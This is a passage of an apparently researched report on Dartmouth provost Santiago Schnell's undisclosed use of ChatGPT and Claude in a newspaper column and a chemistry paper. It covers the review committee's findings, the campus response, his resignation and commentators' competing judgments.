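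The same messages partly support Schnell's claim that AI did not replace his judgment. He asked Claude to tell him what it had changed so he could review it. He noticed that one figure repeated information from its caption and that a label covered a line, and he said he had corrected the introduction himself. The printed requests come from the revision of an existing paper, so they do not suggest that Claude had the idea for the research. But Schnell asked for much more than copyediting, and the publisher required authors to disclose such AI use. He disclosed none, either when he submitted the paper or when it appeared.

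Schnell explained himself to Beilock in an email on 22 September, the day after the student newspaper's investigation. He said he had relied on the journal's pre-2025 instructions to authors and had not checked the new ones, which asked for disclosure. He understood the new rules to cover only using AI to develop a paper, make substantive edits or translate. "This wasn't the case", he wrote, though he thought that a disclosure "would have been the best approach".

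The committee's evidence contradicts both parts of this explanation. It found that the publisher had required authors to disclose AI use since at least 2023, so instructions from 2024 would not have excused him. It also judged from the logs that Claude had edited the manuscript substantially, which Schnell had denied. He could have been mistaken about the date of the rule, because authors who publish often may not reread the instructions each time. A mistake about the edits is harder to explain, although people can disagree about when an edit becomes substantive.

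On 6 October, while the committee was already at work, Schnell wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT to refine the language and improve the exposition, to review the Python code and its documentation, and to check that the manuscript, supporting material and figures were consistent. This correction was fuller than the account he had given Beilock two weeks earlier, but it omitted Claude, the system whose logs the committee had read.

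The omission could have been an oversight by someone who had used several AI tools and forgotten what each had done. Schnell could have checked the logs, but the committee's account does not establish whether he did so before writing. Readers of his correction would not have learned that Claude had edited the paper and produced figures for it.

### The Washington Post column

The committee's other example was the August column, which Schnell also wrote under his name alone. The committee concluded that he had not told the newspaper that he had used AI, and called this a "clear violation" of its policy. That finding did not require the committee to decide whether ChatGPT had written the whole column.

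The Post's rule covers text that AI has manipulated as well as text it has created. On any ordinary reading, AI has manipulated the text if an author asks a chatbot to refine an argument and uses the result. Schnell had already told Semafor what he used ChatGPT for. His explanation reasonably answered the accusation that a machine had written the column for him, but it also described conduct the newspaper did not allow.

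The Post's rule also excludes "editing software", which one could object is too broad, since taken literally it might cover a word processor's spelling checker. The Post presumably does not expect contributors to work without one, and an author might reasonably think the rule was not meant for minor corrections. This would be a better defence if Schnell had only checked his grammar. It does not work well for the arguments, and he could have avoided the problem by telling the editors what he had done.

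There is less evidence about the column than about the chemistry paper. The committee could compare the paper with a record of Schnell's instructions to Claude. He said he had used ChatGPT for the column, but he did not give the committee the logs of his personal accounts. His admission is enough to show that he violated the Post's policy, but it does not show how much of the final wording was his.

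### What the committee concluded

On Beilock's first two questions, the committee found that Schnell had used AI to "materially alter" his published work and had broken publishers' requirements in at least two instances. News coverage was sometimes less careful. ABC News wrote that Semafor's test had found the column was "entirely written by AI", whereas the committee described AI altering his writing. Palmer's article on the resignation was introduced with the claim that he had "overused" AI, but the committee's main findings concerned what AI had changed, what he had failed to disclose and how candid he had been.

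The committee found that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use". His correspondence about the chemistry paper supports this. He first told Beilock that the journal's disclosure rule did not cover what he had done, then gave the journal a longer list of uses that left out Claude. But in August, before anyone at Dartmouth was investigating him, he had acknowledged using ChatGPT on the column. He had also told the student newspaper that he used AI for editing more generally. He did not deny using AI in any of these statements, so "not forthcoming" is a more accurate description than a claim that he had denied it.

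On the last question, about Dartmouth policy, the committee found that Schnell "fell short of the standards" in three documents: the Code of Ethical Conduct, the Academic Honor Principle, best known as the rule for students, and the medical school's policy on professional behaviour. The committee compared his conduct with the standards in each document, but did not follow Dartmouth's procedures for judging complaints under those policies. Its report was advice to the president, not a disciplinary ruling, and recommended no disciplinary action.

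## Did his own use of AI contradict his warnings?

Schnell's use of ChatGPT and Claude did not in itself contradict his known statements, because he had recommended AI tools to professors and administrators. His failure to disclose that use is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In spring 2026 he asked students to disclose in detail how they used AI, then published a newspaper column and a chemistry paper without disclosing his own use. Some students and professors also accused him of breaking Dartmouth's honour code. The college's detailed rules on AI in coursework did not apply to him, but the general principle behind them covers everyone at Dartmouth.

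### How the press presented the contrast

News stories about the resignation usually mentioned the subject of Schnell's August column alongside how he had produced it. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 29 October opened, accurately, with the committee's finding that he had used AI to shape his writing, including a guest column on AI cheating. Further down, the report presented Pangram's label for the column as a fact, although a careful reader could infer from the previous sentence, which mentions Semafor's "AI filter", that the label came from a detector.

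Williams's (2026) Fox headline, *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*, gives the detector a bigger role than the evidence supports. The order of events is right, since Semafor's test started the affair. But anyone who read only the headline would think Schnell resigned because of a Pangram score, when he resigned after a report by a committee that had not used a detector. Williams's summary of the story does credit the committee.

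The IBTimes UK headline described an official "Who Warned Against AI Cheating" but left out his promotion of AI, which made the contrast between his warnings and his own use of AI seem sharper. On 30 November, in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, Hendershott (2026) used the same contrast to criticize Dartmouth, which in her view had made him a scapegoat.

Hypocrisy here could mean that Schnell condemned AI but used it anyway, that he wanted AI-assisted work labelled but left his own unlabelled, or that he broke a rule he held students to. The evidence is different for each possibility.

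### Did he condemn what he did himself?

According to Warner, the student Eli Moyse thought Schnell was hypocritical to use AI to produce a column about students who cheat with it. The column's title lends this some support, as does the essay on Milton, in which Schnell warned that polished prose can take the place of thought. But a person can oppose cheating with AI and still think there are honest ways to use it, as Schnell plainly did. In his reported statements, he never told professors to write without AI.

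A narrower accusation, that Schnell used AI for some of the thinking he believed people have to do for themselves, is more plausible. His essay treated judging whether a conclusion is warranted as that kind of work, and his request that Claude look for scientific problems in the chemistry paper comes close to asking a machine for that judgment. He also said ChatGPT had refined "a few arguments" in the column, which takes more thought than correcting grammar.

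Still, asking for criticism does not mean letting AI make the decision. If ChatGPT supplied the reasoning in the column, Schnell did what he had warned against, but the available evidence does not establish that it did.

### Did he label his own work as he wanted students to?

This accusation is much stronger. Schnell proposed that degrees separate unaided work from work done with AI, but readers of the column could not tell which kind it was. They had good reason to assume it was unaided, because it carried only his name and the Post requires guest writers to confirm that they have not used AI.

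Schnell has a reasonable defence, at least for the column. He was proposing a rule for degrees, which certify what a graduate can do. A newspaper column doesn't certify its writer's abilities, and readers can judge its argument regardless of who or what polished the sentences. He could consistently want transcripts to separate work done with AI from work done without it, without expecting opinion pages to do the same.

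This defence does not work for the essay on Milton, which got less press attention than the column. In that essay, he argued for disclosure on the grounds that people should stand behind their own thinking. That reason does not depend on certification, so it applies equally to a provost. The defence is also weaker for the chemistry paper, because publications do certify a scientist's work to universities, which hire and promote largely on that basis.

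Schnell acknowledged using ChatGPT when Semafor asked, which counts in his favour, but his answer lacked most of the detail he expected of students. He named the tool and said what he had used it for, but not what he had asked it or which of its suggestions he had kept. His October message to the chemistry journal was longer, yet it also listed only purposes and did not describe what ChatGPT had changed. Although no newspaper would print the full account he wanted from students, a sentence or two would have told readers that he had used AI.

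He had never proposed such a rule for professors, so critics can accuse him of applying a lower standard to himself than to students, but not of breaking his own rule.

### Did he break a rule that students must keep?

In October Palmer reported that students and professors thought Schnell had violated the college's honour code. She linked the phrase to Dartmouth's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework*, which cover undergraduates and certain non-degree students, not faculty or administrators.

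Schnell also inherited these rules, which took effect in July 2024, a year before he arrived. The warning behind them came in August 2023, when Kotz (2023), then provost and later the committee's chair, told students that using AI to cheat or plagiarise violated the Academic Honor Principle.

Schnell was nevertheless closer to the student rules than an ordinary professor, because the provost's office is responsible for them. Dartmouth last revised the guidelines on 2 September 2025, two months after he became provost. They include sample acknowledgements for students to copy, some dated 29 August 2025, so the samples probably come from that revision. In one, the student states that Claude proofread an essay, and gives the prompt, model version and date. Schnell's office was therefore showing students how to declare a grammar check while he was provost, though Dartmouth does not name who drafted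 the samples and he may never have read them.

Schnell did not discipline students himself. Dartmouth's *Academic Honor Policy for Undergraduate Students in the Arts and Sciences* assigns enforcement to the Committee on Standards and the dean responsible for undergraduates, so it is more accurate to say that his office held students to the rules than that he did.

Dartmouth's *Academic Honor Principle* (2023), which the faculty adopted to replace a 1962 principle, makes "faculty, staff, and students" responsible for honesty in "teaching, learning, scholarship, and creative work". A chemistry paper is clearly scholarship. An opinion column is harder to classify, though it could count as creative work. Under the undergraduate policy, professors should also uphold integrity by "modeling integrity in their work". In Dartmouth's announcement of the resignation, President Beilock wrote that leaders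 must "model the transparency and human judgment" they expect from students and scholars.

The principle is only a few sentences long and does not mention AI, so it does not specify when an author must declare using AI. In Schnell's case, the publishers' policies specified this. According to Dartmouth's report, the committee found that he "fell short" of the principle. That finding presumably rests on his breach of those policies and his lack of candour about it, not on any rule written for students.

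### The same essay from a student

Suppose a Dartmouth undergraduate writes an essay the way Schnell said he wrote the column. She bases it on her own thinking, has ChatGPT refine a few arguments and check the grammar, and hands it in under her own name without mentioning the software.

Dartmouth's default rule is that "Students may not use GenAI tools for submitted coursework unless expressly permitted." The honour policy accordingly lists AI use beyond the instructor's permission as a form of cheating. If her instructor has not mentioned AI, she has cheated, even if every idea in the essay is hers. If the instructor has allowed it, she must still acknowledge it. The result under each kind of course rule is as follows:

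| Instructor's rule on AI | She does not mention ChatGPT | She acknowledges ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | Violation | Violation, because the default rule bars AI |
| AI barred | Violation | Violation |
| Grammar checks only | Violation | Violation, because ChatGPT also refined the arguments |
| Editing and help with arguments allowed | Violation, because she must acknowledge AI | No violation |

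Her essay breaks the rules whatever the instructor decided, because she did not declare the AI. If she had declared it, the instructor's rules would determine whether the essay was allowed. An instructor might conceivably waive acknowledgements, but the only choice the guidelines clearly give instructors is what form an acknowledgement takes.

Dartmouth students can break the rules through carelessness or negligence, though the college considers intent, among other factors, when deciding how to respond. Students may not assume that permission in one course carries over to another, even with the same instructor. A student who relied on last year's syllabus, as Schnell said he had relied on the journal's old instructions, would still have broken the rules.

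It is harder to predict what would happen to her. An instructor who finds that the evidence supports the suspicion should report it to the college's Office of Community Standards & Accountability, and Dartmouth then considers the case based on context and precedent. A student who had polished her own draft would presumably fare better than one who had bought an essay.

Schnell's publishers were in roughly the same position as her instructor. The Post was like an instructor who bars AI, so disclosing his use of it would not have made the column acceptable. The chemistry journal was like one who allows AI if students acknowledge it, so a few accurate sentences of acknowledgement would probably have kept him within its rules.

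### Students write to learn, professionals to publish

A defender of Schnell could object that a student's essay and a provost's column serve different purposes. An instructor assigns an essay because writing it teaches the student something, and nobody needs the essay afterwards, whereas a newspaper column has to be worth reading. Schnell had drawn the same distinction in the essay on Milton. That distinction explains why a college might bar AI from coursework but let its professors use it.

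Newspapers also tolerate help that colleges would not. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) reports that junior staff and public relations firms have long ghostwritten opinion pieces for prominent people. A Dartmouth student who paid a ghostwriter would be committing what the honour policy calls contract cheating.

Some editors extend this tolerance to AI. Albergotti reports that after the argument over Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-written piece, Paul Gigot, the Wall Street Journal's opinion editor, said what mattered was whether a piece reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. If Schnell's account of his column is true, the column would easily meet both criteria.

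But he published it in the Post, which had a stricter rule. Newspapers have different rules on AI. The New York Times prohibits its use in "developing and drafting guest essays". In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a guest column conceding that AI had shortened the text, which its rules did not allow. A writer may well prefer the Journal's policy, but he cannot apply it to a newspaper with a different one.

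The argument also has less force for a scientific paper. Other chemists may want to rely on its figures and code, so it matters to them how the author produced them. And Schnell had said that a provost who does research can be a "role model" for students, which makes it hard for him to treat how he produces his publications as nobody else's concern.

### Is an edited text still the author's?

Schnell's main defence was that the substance of the writing was his own and AI had edited it. Hendershott supports him by comparing AI to the copy editor who corrected her latest book and partly revised some sentences. The comparison is fair for light corrections, since few people would call a copy editor a co-author. However, it does not address the finding that he broke the Post's rule, which applies regardless of who had the ideas.

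Warner disputes that the result is still Schnell's writing. He accepts that Pangram is fallible, and says that small changes to a text can change its verdict from 100% AI to 100% human. He bases his argument instead on Schnell not denying that he used AI to produce text he presented as his own. Schnell had told the student newspaper, "I am fully responsible for any text under my signature." Warner replies that Schnell may be responsible for the text but did not write it, and that at best he had replaced writing with "AI-assisted text generation".

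Warner then goes further and suggests that Schnell may have moved towards fully automated text production, based on the 100% scores. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a thorough AI edit of a human draft can also score 100%. Even the more modest claim is too strong if Schnell's account is true, since someone who drafts a text and accepts a machine's rewording has done some of the writing. But Warner is right that taking responsibility for a text is different from writing it, as when a minister answers for a speech that an aide wrote. Warner also thinks that a student who produced text this way without disclosing it would be in significant trouble, which is consistent with Dartmouth's rules.

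He was less hostile to AI than the title of his piece suggests. He called President Beilock's view that universities should teach students to use AI productively "very sensible", and thought her enthusiasm might leave Schnell in a secure position, though Schnell resigned five weeks later.

The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026), a blog post of 14 October, develops the point about responsibility without using detector scores. The blogger argues that a Pangram flag is not proof, partly because people pick up the habits of AI text by reading it. Any detector bias against non-native speakers is also irrelevant, since Schnell admitted that he used language models extensively. The blogger reads Schnell as implying that readers should not care how much of an article he wrote as long as he is willing to sign it.

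The blogger tests this argument on programming, where it should be most persuasive because most people want software to work and do not regard it as personal expression. Indradhanush Gupta, a programmer, had stopped crediting Claude as co-author of his code because he thought sharing the credit made it easier to shirk responsibility for mistakes. The blogger replies with an analogy to compilers, which translate code written in a readable language such as C into assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers may inspect and even adjust the assembly, but they do not claim to have authored it, and they can still take full responsibility for the finished software.

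Keeping the distinction also helps programmers find faults more easily when a compiler makes a mistake, because they know which part the machine produced. The post therefore favours a proposal by the computer scientist Carson Gross to store a written description of the software next to the code that an AI generated from it, so that anyone could see what the person had intended and what the machine had added.

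The analogy with a compiler is imperfect. A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of the code exactly, while a language model that refines an argument may change it. This difference strengthens the blogger's argument, because it gives a writer less claim to a chatbot's output than a programmer has to a compiler's. But Schnell says he gave ChatGPT an essay he had already written, and many of his sentences may have survived, whereas a programmer's lines of C do not survive being compiled into assembly.

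The practical reason applies most directly to the chemistry paper. A chemist who found a mistake in a figure that Claude had generated would want to know where the mistake came from, and could not learn that from Schnell's willingness to answer for the paper.

### Writing in a second language

Schnell mentioned that he was not a native English speaker when he questioned the fairness of AI detectors. That could also be a reason for using ChatGPT. Someone who thinks in Spanish may have an excellent argument but struggle to make it sound natural to American readers, and software is cheaper and faster than a human editor. Schnell had published in English for years before ChatGPT existed, so he could manage without it, but he could still reasonably want the help.

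Writing in a second language is a good reason to use AI, but not much of a reason to leave that use undeclared. Declaring it in the chemistry paper would have done him very little harm. The Post is a harder case because it banned AI editing, so he could not have both followed the rule and honestly declared his use. Such a ban probably burdens second-language writers more than others, and he could fairly have raised that objection with the editors before he submitted the column. By his own account, they put the piece through several rounds of edits, so he would have had human help with the English anyway.

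Dartmouth's guidelines for students contain no general exception for second-language writers either. A student writing in her second language would need her instructor's permission to have ChatGPT correct her English, and would have to acknowledge the help.

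## How did Dartmouth's students, faculty and leaders respond?

In September 2026, after the student newspaper published its investigation, some students and professors called for Schnell's dismissal and accused Dartmouth of a double standard on AI. In response, President Beilock ordered a review and invited the campus to discuss the technology. Faculty leaders planned a no-confidence vote in Schnell, but he resigned on 28 October, less than two weeks before it was due. Beilock said the resignation was his own decision and did not change Dartmouth's approach to AI. Students' and professors' reactions to the resignation are much less documented than their anger in September.

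### Calls for his dismissal in September

Palmer reported on 29 September that "some students and faculty" wanted Dartmouth to fire its provost. The review Beilock had announced four days earlier had apparently not satisfied them, although some may have made the demand before they knew of it. "Some" could mean a dozen people or several hundred. A photo caption with the article called the reaction a "firestorm", which conveys how angry people were but doesn't indicate their number.

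The critics argued that Schnell had violated the honour code, as Palmer explained a month later. The student Eli Moyse, whom Warner cited in September, accused Schnell of hypocrisy but did not necessarily want him to lose his job.

Schnell's own statement to Semafor already showed that he had broken the Washington Post's rule, which was a reason to dismiss him at once. But Dartmouth considers the evidence before it punishes a student, and that favours waiting in Schnell's case too. In late September, most of the evidence about his other writing still came from an AI detector, and the committee had not yet read his Claude logs.

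Press coverage probably under-represents professors who sympathised with Schnell or wanted to see the evidence, because they had less reason to contact a reporter than those who were angry. The faculty had disagreed publicly about the Anthropic partnership in January, so they are unlikely to have all agreed about him.

### The complaint of a double standard

The complaint about a double standard extended beyond Schnell. According to Palmer, students and faculty objected to a perceived double standard in Dartmouth's AI policies while its leaders were presenting AI as part of what the university offered. Beilock had called for "more AI" at Dartmouth.

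Dartmouth's written policies treated students and professors differently. Students had binding rules on AI in coursework. For people using AI at work, Dartmouth's information technology office published guidelines in May 2026 that it called "general best practices", according to The Dartmouth's *Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer* (2026). These guidelines were advisory, so an employee who ignored them would not face a hearing. Professors still had to follow their publishers' rules and Dartmouth's general principle of honesty, but had nothing as specific as the student guidelines.

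Tim Tregubov, a computer science professor, told the newspaper in May that it was "good" for faculty to be "transparent" about their use of AI, and he warned colleagues who expected their students not to use it. He was not opposed to AI and said he had built an AI system to help students understand AI-generated code. He spoke three months before Schnell's column and was not commenting on him, but Schnell's critics applied much the same principle to him in September.

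James Dobson, the English professor who had written Dartmouth's report on AI, called the office's advice "generally good". He said faculty and staff clearly needed more guidance and training, citing "recent events" that the newspaper had covered. Those events did not include the column, which was published three months later. If Dobson was right, ignorance might explain some of the faculty's lapses with AI. It is a poor excuse for Schnell, because his office handled much of the planning for AI and he had written in the spring about how students should disclose their use of it.

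### Beilock's letter of 25 September

Beilock announced the review in a public letter titled "A Review and a Community Conversation on AI". In Dartmouth's report, the committee quoted her as asking for "a rigorous, objective review" of how Schnell had used AI, "measured against the criteria of the publications to which he submitted his work". She also wrote that she expected senior leaders to hold themselves to the highest standards, and she repeated that sentence when he resigned.

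Publishers' criteria were a practical choice because they were written down and Dartmouth had no detailed rules of its own on AI in professors' publications. However, a review limited to them could not have dealt with the complaint about the honour code, since Schnell might have satisfied every editor and still fallen short of what Dartmouth expects of its members. Beilock also asked the committee whether Schnell's conduct would violate Dartmouth policy, which allowed it to consider the critics' main argument, and it did so.

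Palmer wrote that Beilock convened the committee "in response to the outcry". The timing fits this, since she acted within days of the student newspaper's investigation but had not done so after the Semafor report. Apart from any pressure on campus, she could reasonably have thought that only the newspaper's findings needed a formal review. Semafor had flagged one column, for which Schnell had offered an explanation, while the newspaper had flagged a run of articles that included academic papers.

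### The October discussion and the planned vote

The "community conversation" in the letter's title was presumably an October event where nearly 400 people filled the Grand Ballroom of the Hanover Inn to discuss AI in higher education. The figure comes from Beilock's later letter, which Dartmouth published on 28 October. She wrote that they had grappled with "difficult questions" but did not say what the questions were or whether anyone had asked about the provost. He would have been an obvious topic because the committee was probably still at work. The attendance shows only that many people at Dartmouth cared about AI, and some may have come to defend it.

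The planned vote of no confidence was more clearly about Schnell. In such a vote, faculty members formally declare whether they still trust an administrator to lead. It usually has no legal force, because the president and trustees decide who holds the job. But it can make the job very hard, particularly for a provost, who depends on professors' cooperation in academic matters and controls the budget they work with.

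Only "faculty leaders", as Palmer called them, were to vote. They had probably scheduled the vote before they could read the committee's report, which reached Beilock only on 27 October, the day before Palmer's article. If so, the newspapers' findings and Schnell's admissions had already concerned them enough to act. They would not necessarily have voted against him, since people can support holding a vote simply to settle a question. His resignation made the vote unnecessary.

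### Beilock's letter of 28 October

In her second letter, Beilock quoted the committee's main conclusion in full and linked to its report. She wrote that Schnell had resigned "out of respect for his colleagues and the institution" and was leaving the university. She added, "This was his decision", and thanked him for his leadership.

There is no public evidence that Beilock forced Schnell out, though he may have resigned under heavy pressure. By 28 October, he had received a finding that he was "not forthcoming", and faculty leaders were less than two weeks from voting on whether they trusted him. He had made no public comment, so the only account of his motives is Beilock's. She did not explain why he left Dartmouth altogether, when provosts who step down often stay on as professors.

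She added that people at Dartmouth had different views on how and when to use AI. Staying at the forefront of the technology, she wrote, meant leading in a "fluid and fast-changing" environment, so leaders had to model transparency and human judgment. That description of the environment is generally fair, but it does little to explain Schnell's conduct. According to the committee, the chemistry publisher's disclosure rule was not new, and the Post's rule was simple enough to state in one sentence.

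Beilock treated the affair as one leader's failure to be open about his use of AI, not as a reason to use less AI. A supporter of her strategy would say that she was right, because a few sentences of disclosure would have prevented much of the trouble. A sceptical professor could reply that an administration that promotes AI so strongly should expect its members to rely on it, and should have set rules for them first. Beilock wrote in her letter that the community still had to "establish shared AI norms", but she announced no new rule for faculty or administrators, and no review of the publications that the committee had not had time to examine.

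### After the resignation

The first news reports of the resignation were mostly about the committee's findings and Beilock's letter. Palmer described critics on campus in her article of 28 October, but the demands she recalled were from before the review. Those demands are not evidence that the same people were relieved when Schnell left or thought the matter closed. Some may have thought that he had done the honourable thing, and others that Dartmouth had lost a provost over a few missing disclosures. The September coverage does not show how many held either view.

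In an interview Dartmouth published on 6 November, the interviewer asked Matthew Delmont, the interim provost, how he saw his role "especially right now". Without mentioning Schnell or AI, he said he wanted to provide stability and to spend the next 20 months strengthening communication within Dartmouth and removing barriers to research and creative work. Better communication alone might not satisfy the professors who had complained about the Anthropic partnership, because they had wanted a part in the decision.

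Delmont had most recently been an associate dean, and earlier he had advised the previous president on faculty diversity. Beilock replaced a scientist who had promoted AI with a historian who already knew the institution well. In her letter, she praised his leadership and listed his books on African American history, but she did not describe the choice as a concession to the sceptics. Delmont's description of the job does not make clear what he thinks Dartmouth should do about AI.

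### The conference and the student survey

The conference "AI at 70: What Must Remain Human?" opened the day after the announcement but was not a response to the affair. Dartmouth (2026) had announced it in August, promising "a focus on human judgment". Schnell had tried to answer a question similar to the one in its title in his essay on Milton.

Dartmouth's *Conference Schedule* listed three days of sessions, all livestreamed for free. On the first morning, the chair of the trustees was to give a welcome, and Beilock was then to interview Mira Murati, an alumna who founded the AI company Thinking Machines. Sessions on governing AI, with Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, and on AI in medicine were to follow. The organisers promised speakers who disagreed about the technology's value, costs and limits, and Beilock wrote that the conference would include people who questioned how AI was used. Holding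 the event as planned was consistent with her view that Schnell's conduct was no reason to retreat from AI, though Dartmouth could hardly have cancelled a large conference at a day's notice.

On 30 October the economist Bruce Sacerdote presented the first Dartmouth AI Survey there. Dartmouth (2026) reported that more than 1,500 of its own students and 1,000 college students across the United States took part between June and September. The survey did not ask about Schnell, and students began answering it two months before his column appeared. It does give a better idea of what they thought about AI and writing than a few quotations can:

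| Answer | Dartmouth students | US college students |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI can hurt writing skills | 92% | 84% |
| I use AI to draft essays | about 17% | 23% |
| AI skills will be critical to my career | 74% | 55% |

Dartmouth's students were more worried than others about AI's effect on writing, and more convinced that they would need AI. Schnell had publicly taken a similar position.

Dartmouth undergraduates believed that 63% of their peers drafted essays with AI, but only 17% said they did so themselves. Both figures cannot be right. Some students probably did not admit to something that Dartmouth forbids by default, and others probably overestimated how much their classmates cheat. Among all the college students in the survey, 70% thought that AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39% felt pressure to use it because their peers did. People who believe that others are gaining an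 unfair advantage may be quick to resent a provost who does not declare his own use of AI, but the survey did not test this.

Schnell said he had used ChatGPT to improve a draft, which was closer to another practice in the survey. Of the US students, 52% said that going back and forth with AI produced better work than they did alone. Many students could therefore understand why he used it and still object that he had not told anyone.

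Opinion also varied by subject. At Dartmouth, 70% of science students said AI deepened their understanding, compared with 67% in the social sciences and 48% in the arts and humanities. Differences between fields were about twice as large as those between class years.

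## How did outside commentators judge the resignation?

Outside commentators disagreed about whether Schnell deserved to lose his post. Hendershott gave the fullest defence, arguing that Dartmouth had promoted AI for years and then scapegoated Schnell for using it as an editor. Scholars quoted in The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) thought Dartmouth had lacked clear rules. Other commentators objected more to his lack of openness about using AI than to the use itself. That view fits the committee's evidence best, though it does not settle whether he had to resign.

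### Hendershott's defence

Hendershott's essay appeared a month after the resignation in Crisis Magazine, a Catholic opinion magazine. The Catholic press had admired Schnell well before the affair. The National Catholic Register had profiled him under a headline about his trying to save higher education, calling him "a world-renowned mathematical biologist and a devoted Catholic." Hendershott likewise calls him one of the most celebrated scholars in the country. She plainly writes as a supporter, though that has no bearing on whether she is right.

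She first accuses Dartmouth of inconsistency. She writes that it presented AI as the future of learning and scholarship, then "sacrificed" its chief academic officer for embracing that future more eagerly than Dartmouth was ready to. She calls the irony "almost Shakespearean".

Hendershott also argues that AI gave Schnell the kind of help editors have long provided. She accepts his account that he used it mainly to make his writing clearer and to work faster, and mentions that he speaks and writes in five languages. She had just relied on similar help for her ninth book. Her copy editor corrected grammar and punctuation, pointed out unclear arguments, found wrong dates, percentages and footnotes, rewrote parts of some sentences, and cut the worst clichés, but the ideas remained Hendershott's. If she had asked AI for the same changes, she writes, she might have met a fate like Schnell's.

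She concludes that people no longer distinguish between thinking and editing. In her view, Schnell's critics, including President Beilock, cared that AI had been used but not about what it had done.

### Did AI do more than edit?

Hendershott writes that nothing in the public record suggests AI supplied Schnell's "scientific expertise, research findings, or intellectual judgment". She includes Beilock's letter in that record and calls it dismissive. But the letter also linked to the committee's report, which Dartmouth had made public, and the report describes the work on the chemistry paper in some detail. Claude's tasks overlap only partly with those of her copy editor:

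| Task | Hendershott's copy editor | Claude, on Schnell's chemistry paper |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the wording | Corrected errors and partly revised some sentences | Substantially edited the manuscript |
| Looking for mistakes | Checked dates, percentages and footnotes | Received a request to find scientific problems and contradictions |
| Fixing computer code | Not part of the job | Yes |
| Making figures | Not part of the job | Yes |

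Her claim about research findings holds up, because the committee did not report that Claude had the idea for the paper or discovered its results. Her claim about expertise is weaker, because Schnell asked Claude to review the paper as someone "with expertise in nonlinear chemical dynamics and mathematical chemical kinetics". Refereeing a paper on reaction kinetics requires knowledge of chemistry, unlike copy-editing work such as spotting a wrong date. The committee gave examples of his requests but not Claude's answers, so the examples do not establish whether the criticism was any good or whether he followed it.

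She also concludes that the technology worked "primarily as an editor and not an author", which is wrong, or at least incomplete, for this paper. Fixing code and drawing figures are not editing. The figures in such a paper present part of the science, and a co-author or research assistant would often make them. Schnell also had both ChatGPT and Claude draft a "response", presumably to the journal's reviewers, and defending a paper to its reviewers is an author's job. He did check some of the results, so he did not leave the paper entirely to the software.

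Hendershott's description may be accurate for the Washington Post column. But Schnell did not hand over the logs that could confirm or refute it, so the lack of public evidence against him on this point is only weak support for it.

Another difficulty with the copy-editor comparison is that Schnell's publishers did not know about the AI. A publisher ordinarily knows that a copy editor has worked on a book, and Hendershott and her editor tracked every change. If Hendershott had used AI for the same corrections, her position would have depended on her publisher's rules and whether she followed them.

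### Was he a scapegoat?

Hendershott is right that Dartmouth promoted AI heavily, but her claim that it did so for "more than a decade" is hard to support. The proposal for an "AI-native university" and the agreement with Anthropic both date from 2025. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, a planned chatbot called Evergreen may advise students on anything from relationships to fraternities and sororities, and the careers office encourages them to use AI to write job applications. A job application is supposed to represent the applicant, much as a column represents its author, so a student could reasonably wonder why Dartmouth recommends AI for applications when a provost resigned after using it for a column.

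The Post had told its writers not to use AI, and Schnell submitted the column anyway. If an employer told applicants not to use AI, Dartmouth's students would be in the same position, and the careers office would be giving them bad advice.

Dartmouth itself provided the Claude account from which the committee took its most detailed evidence, and this supports Hendershott more than anything in her own argument. When Dartmouth announced the partnership, it offered staff as well as students a model that was "secure, reliable, and tailored specifically for academic environments". Schnell's logs from this official tool became evidence against him, while his personal accounts stayed private. Other professors may conclude that it is safer to keep their AI use off Dartmouth's systems, which would make undisclosed use harder to find. Still, the committee had good reason to read the logs, since it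 had to find out what he had done.

The two breaches the committee found were Schnell's own, so he was not a scapegoat in the strict sense of someone blamed for other people's faults. A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Beilock asked the committee to examine only the provost, so any colleagues who had left similar disclosures out of their papers faced no such review. That would be a reason to review their papers too, but it would not excuse Schnell's breaches.

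Hendershott's complaint that critics cared only about the presence of AI fits the September dispute reasonably well, because people were then arguing over Pangram scores, which cannot show who did the thinking. The complaint does not fit the committee, which Beilock had explicitly asked to find out how Schnell used AI. The text of Beilock's letter that Dartmouth published has only three sentences on his departure, one of which thanks him and wishes him well. Readers may disagree about whether that is dismissive.

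### The argument that the rules were unclear

The College Fix, a conservative news site that publishes student journalists, ran its article on 17 November. Its reporter, Ava Mae Yates of Clemson University, quoted a scholar who asked, "Who can hang a man in the wild, wild west", and thought the phrase accurately described AI in higher education. The question reflects a familiar legal idea that people should be able to find out what is forbidden before anyone punishes them for it.

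This is a fair description of Dartmouth's own policies. The university had only advisory guidance and general standards of conduct for professors. Yet in December 2025 it had promised to help Anthropic and Amazon "define what the role of AI should be in teaching and research". Almost a year later, Beilock was still writing about shared norms that the community had yet to establish. Dartmouth should probably have told its own professors what AI's role was before offering to help two companies define it.

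But the committee's clearest findings did not depend on Dartmouth's rules, because the Post and the chemistry publisher had clear rules of their own. The scholars' objection applies better to the committee's finding that Schnell "fell short" of Dartmouth's standards. Even there it is only partly convincing, because a general duty of honesty can cover a new technology without naming it. Schnell was also well placed to propose guidelines for faculty, since his office was responsible for Dartmouth's guidelines for students.

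EWTN News, another Catholic outlet, was more cautious than Hendershott. *Santiago Schnell resigns as Dartmouth provost over AI use* (2026) presented the case as an illustration of the "thorny questions" that AI raises in professional writing. Its summary neither defends nor condemns Schnell, although EWTN had given him a friendly platform in January. The summary is a little too general, since whether to follow a newspaper's stated rule is not an especially thorny question.

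### Was the fault in using AI or in hiding it?

David Manney (2026) took up the question of honesty in *Dartmouth's Provost Had AI Help, but Honesty Required His Own Contribution*, published the day after the resignation on PJ Media, a conservative opinion site. The title says Schnell had help and faults his honesty, but it does not go as far as arguing that every provost who omits a disclosure must resign. The most developed criticisms of Schnell, by Warner and the blogger The Floating Continent, appeared before he resigned, so they did not judge the resignation itself. The blogger called it "astonishing" that Schnell had used a language model on an email playing down his reliance on language models, but proposed crediting the machine for its share of the work, which a provost could have done without leaving office.

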